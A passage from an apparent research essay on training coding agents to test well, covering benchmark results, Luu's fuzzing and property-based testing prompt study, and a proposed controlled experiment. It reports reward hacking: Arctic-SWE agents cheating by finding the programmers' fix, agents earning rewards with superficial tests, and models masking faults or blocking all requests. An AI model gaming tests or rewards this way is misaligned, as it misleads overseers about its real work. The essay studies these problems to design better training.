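| None beyond the base model | 7.0% | 9.4% | 6.6% |
| SWE-Gym | 20.6% | 3.3% | 7.2% |
| R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 3.3% | 9.5% |
| SWE-smith | 40.2% | 13.8% | 7.5% |
| Mixed tasks | 31.2% | 18.1% | 10.4% |

Two of the three issue-trained agents became much worse at reproducing issues, while the third, SWE-smith, gained over four points on SWT-Bench. All three gained less than three points at building libraries. The agent with mixed training did best on both tasks, with only 704 training examples.

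Practice at writing tests may also help with fixing bugs. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 11.0% on SWE-bench Verified after training on 493 examples of general programming and issue fixing. Adding 211 examples of reproducing issues and building libraries raised the score to 17.0%. The larger number of examples could explain some of that rise, but increasing the examples from 213 to 493 without these two kinds of work had not improved the score.

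All these agents learned by imitating recorded runs, so a model trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for passing tests, may not show the same losses. Shenfeld and colleagues found that reinforcement learning harmed unrelated skills less than imitation did. Zhu, Gandhi and Neubig leave reinforcement learning to future work.

Some evidence suggests that reinforcement learning carries over between programming languages. Liu and colleagues trained only on Python tasks, yet the overall improvement on a multi-language version of SWE-bench Pro matched the improvement on its Python part, at about 21 to 22 points for the smaller model. The test agent in *ExecCritic*, also trained only on Python, wrote sound tests for 66.7% of tasks in Rust, 58.3% in C++, 26.1% in C and 2.4% in Java. Those figures have no untrained baseline, so they don't show how much the agent gained from training. Both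 studies tested the agent on the same job it was trained to do.

### Agents told to use a technique

Training might be unnecessary if models already knew how to use fuzzing or property-based testing well, because a developer could just ask them to. Luu, a programmer who spent a decade at a chip company that relied almost entirely on randomized tests, tried this in 2026 in *How well do agents use test/verification techniques?*

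Each agent had to write an implementation of Zstd, a data-compression format, in Rust. It had the public specification but no internet access and none of the tests. The agents were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, run at medium or very high effort. Luu compared 26 prompts. One contained no advice on testing. Nine named a formal method, in which a tool proves or exhaustively checks properties of a program or a model of it. Most of the others named a testing technique or library, and one just told the agent to make no mistakes. Another four conditions supplied a skill, a file of instructions that the agent can open while it works. Luu ran each condition 80 times at each effort setting, for about 4,800 runs in total. The score was the share of runs that passed every hidden test.

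No technique clearly won. A short skill that Luu wrote in about two minutes scored highest, and the prompt without advice scored well above average. At very high effort, fuzzing and property-based testing did slightly better on average than the formal methods. Test-driven development, in which the programmer writes each test before the code, did poorly, as Luu had predicted.

The exact ranking means little, because a share measured on 80 runs has a 95% margin of error of up to 11 points, and among 30 conditions some will come out on top by luck. The popular ECC skill, for example, scored almost as well as no advice. But 7 agents never opened it, 9 opened it late, and all 16 passed every test. Among the agents that opened it early enough for it to influence them, the score was below average.

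What the agents did is more informative than how they scored, because they seldom used the technique in a way that could find bugs:

- With QuickCheck, a library for property-based testing, 63 of 160 agents checked only one property.
- Agents told to fuzz mostly sent random bytes, which the program rejected as invalid before reaching any interesting code. Only 10 of 160 generated structured inputs, and about half of those found real bugs.
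- Agents told to use mutation testing mostly wrote ordinary tests and changed a few things by hand.
- None of the 160 agents told to use differential testing wrote a second full implementation to compare with the first, and those that duplicated a part often put the same bug in both versions.
- With the proof tool Verus, agents proved facts about arithmetic that had little to do with the bugs, and sometimes proved only what they had assumed.

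Many of the tests had the same weakness as the three for `split`, whose totals all divide evenly. Zstd can store data in four separate streams, and agents often tested this with four identical streams, so mixing up their order changed nothing. Zstd also requires the program to read some bits in reverse. Luu's skill told agents to choose inputs for which a right and a wrong program would give different results. One agent correctly named the reversed order as a risk but tested it with a sequence that was the same in both directions, so its program passed even though it had the order wrong.

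This experiment tested instructions and didn't change the model's weights, so it doesn't show that training with these techniques would fail. In training, the developers would run the fuzzer or the mutation tool, and the agent would get the results whether or not it knew how to use the tool. The experiment does suggest that if agents were rewarded merely for using a technique, they could easily earn the reward with superficial tests.

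It also gives some reason to think models could learn to test better. If 5 in 160 attempts use fuzzing to find a real bug, about 22% of groups of eight attempts contain at least one that does, which is enough to give GRPO something to reinforce. Luu wonders why AI companies have not built training tasks for effective testing, though outsiders can't see what they train on.

The results come from one model and mainly one program, though Luu reports similar behaviour on the email protocol IMAP, with 40 runs per condition. In an earlier post on the same task, Luu explains that the hidden tests check cases anyone could easily derive from the specification, not extreme corner cases. A technique that helps only with very rare inputs would therefore not have improved the results.

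### Failures after release

No training result reaches the fifth step, partly because software in use gives poor feedback. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, describe the signs of success in such software as "noisy, delayed, and sparse". They propose using this feedback and 24 features of the agent's behaviour to train a critic, a model that scores an agent's work. Developers could then use the critic's scores as a reward.

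User reports can also improve the tests. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu describes a system at his workplace that turns support tickets into proposed fixes and tries to add tests that would have caught each bug. Such tests would be useful for training because they cover failures that people ran into. So far, though, the system has been used to improve one company's software, not to train a model.

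Failures are rare, so measuring directly whether training reduces them takes many pull requests. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that 3.68% of agents' merged pull requests soon needed a fix. If training lowered that to the human rate of 2.34%, researchers would need about 2,500 merged pull requests from each version of the model to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. They would need about 9,400 from each to detect a halving in a kind of fault that affects only 0.5% of pull requests. A company with a widely used coding agent could collect that many, but few academic groups could.

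### A decisive experiment

A smaller experiment could settle much of the question before anyone turns to software in use. Researchers would train copies of one model on the same tasks, with the same written requirements, number of attempts and training steps. The only difference would be the tests that supply the reward:

| Copy | Tests in the reward |
|---|---|
| A | Ordinary tests only |
| B | Ordinary tests, plus tests that trigger faults and accept any result except a crash |
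| C | Ordinary tests, plus tests that trigger the same faults and require the response in the specification |

Comparing A with C would show whether tests of rare failures make programs more complete. Comparing B with C would show whether carelessly written tests teach a model to hide errors, as many programmers suspect. The untrained model would take the same final tests, to show which behavior was there before the training. Each copy needs several runs with different random seeds.

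The training should leave out whole types of fault. For example, copies B and C might train on invalid arguments and damaged files, and the final tests would add dropped connections and full disks. In a second round, the researchers would swap the two groups. If C improved only on the types it trained on, it would have learned those cases and little else. Improvement on the withheld types would be evidence of a general habit. If C handled the withheld types worse than it did before training and worse than A did, it would have shifted its effort to whatever the tests covered, as the incentive explanation predicts.

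A single pass rate would hide the most important differences, so the experiment needs three scores. The first is the share of triggered faults that the program handles as the specification requires. The second is the share that it masks by continuing with a false or empty value. The third is lost function, the share of requests that the program wrongly refuses or no longer serves when nothing has gone wrong.

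Suppose two models both handle 60% of faults correctly. One masks 35% and crashes on 5%, while the other masks 5% and crashes on 35%. They have the same pass rate, but the first leaves far more false data behind. The score for lost function guards against a different shortcut, such as a version of `get_price` that avoids giving items away by blocking every sale.

The researchers should compute the first two scores only on programs that pass the ordinary tests, and should use the same tasks before and after training. People who have not seen any of the programs should write the final tests from the specification. To trigger a fault, the test system could replace a working service with one that fails in a chosen way, as Dip and colleagues did with their APIs.

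*Arctic-SWE* points to two further precautions. The first is to block the agent's access to the internet and the project's history. In one check, an agent with access to both cheated in 19 of 60 attempts, mostly by finding the programmers' fix. It solved 65% of the tasks with that access and 50% when the researchers blocked both. The second precaution is to keep testing old skills. The smaller model's score on a sample of tasks retired from training fell from 0.95 to 0.85 over 150 steps, and the drop barely showed in the training reward. A model could likewise forget how to handle a rare failure once the relevant tasks drop out of training.

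The last part of the experiment would use bugs that nobody planted. Researchers could collect bugs in real projects that came from a missed rare case, and return each project to just before its programmers wrote the faulty feature. Each copy of the model would then write that feature from the original request. Researchers would then run the test that the programmers added after discovering the bug, to see whether the model had made the same mistake. This would measure whether training helps a model avoid natural bugs, which none of the repair benchmarks measures. The bugs should be newer than the model's training data, so that no copy has already seen the fix.
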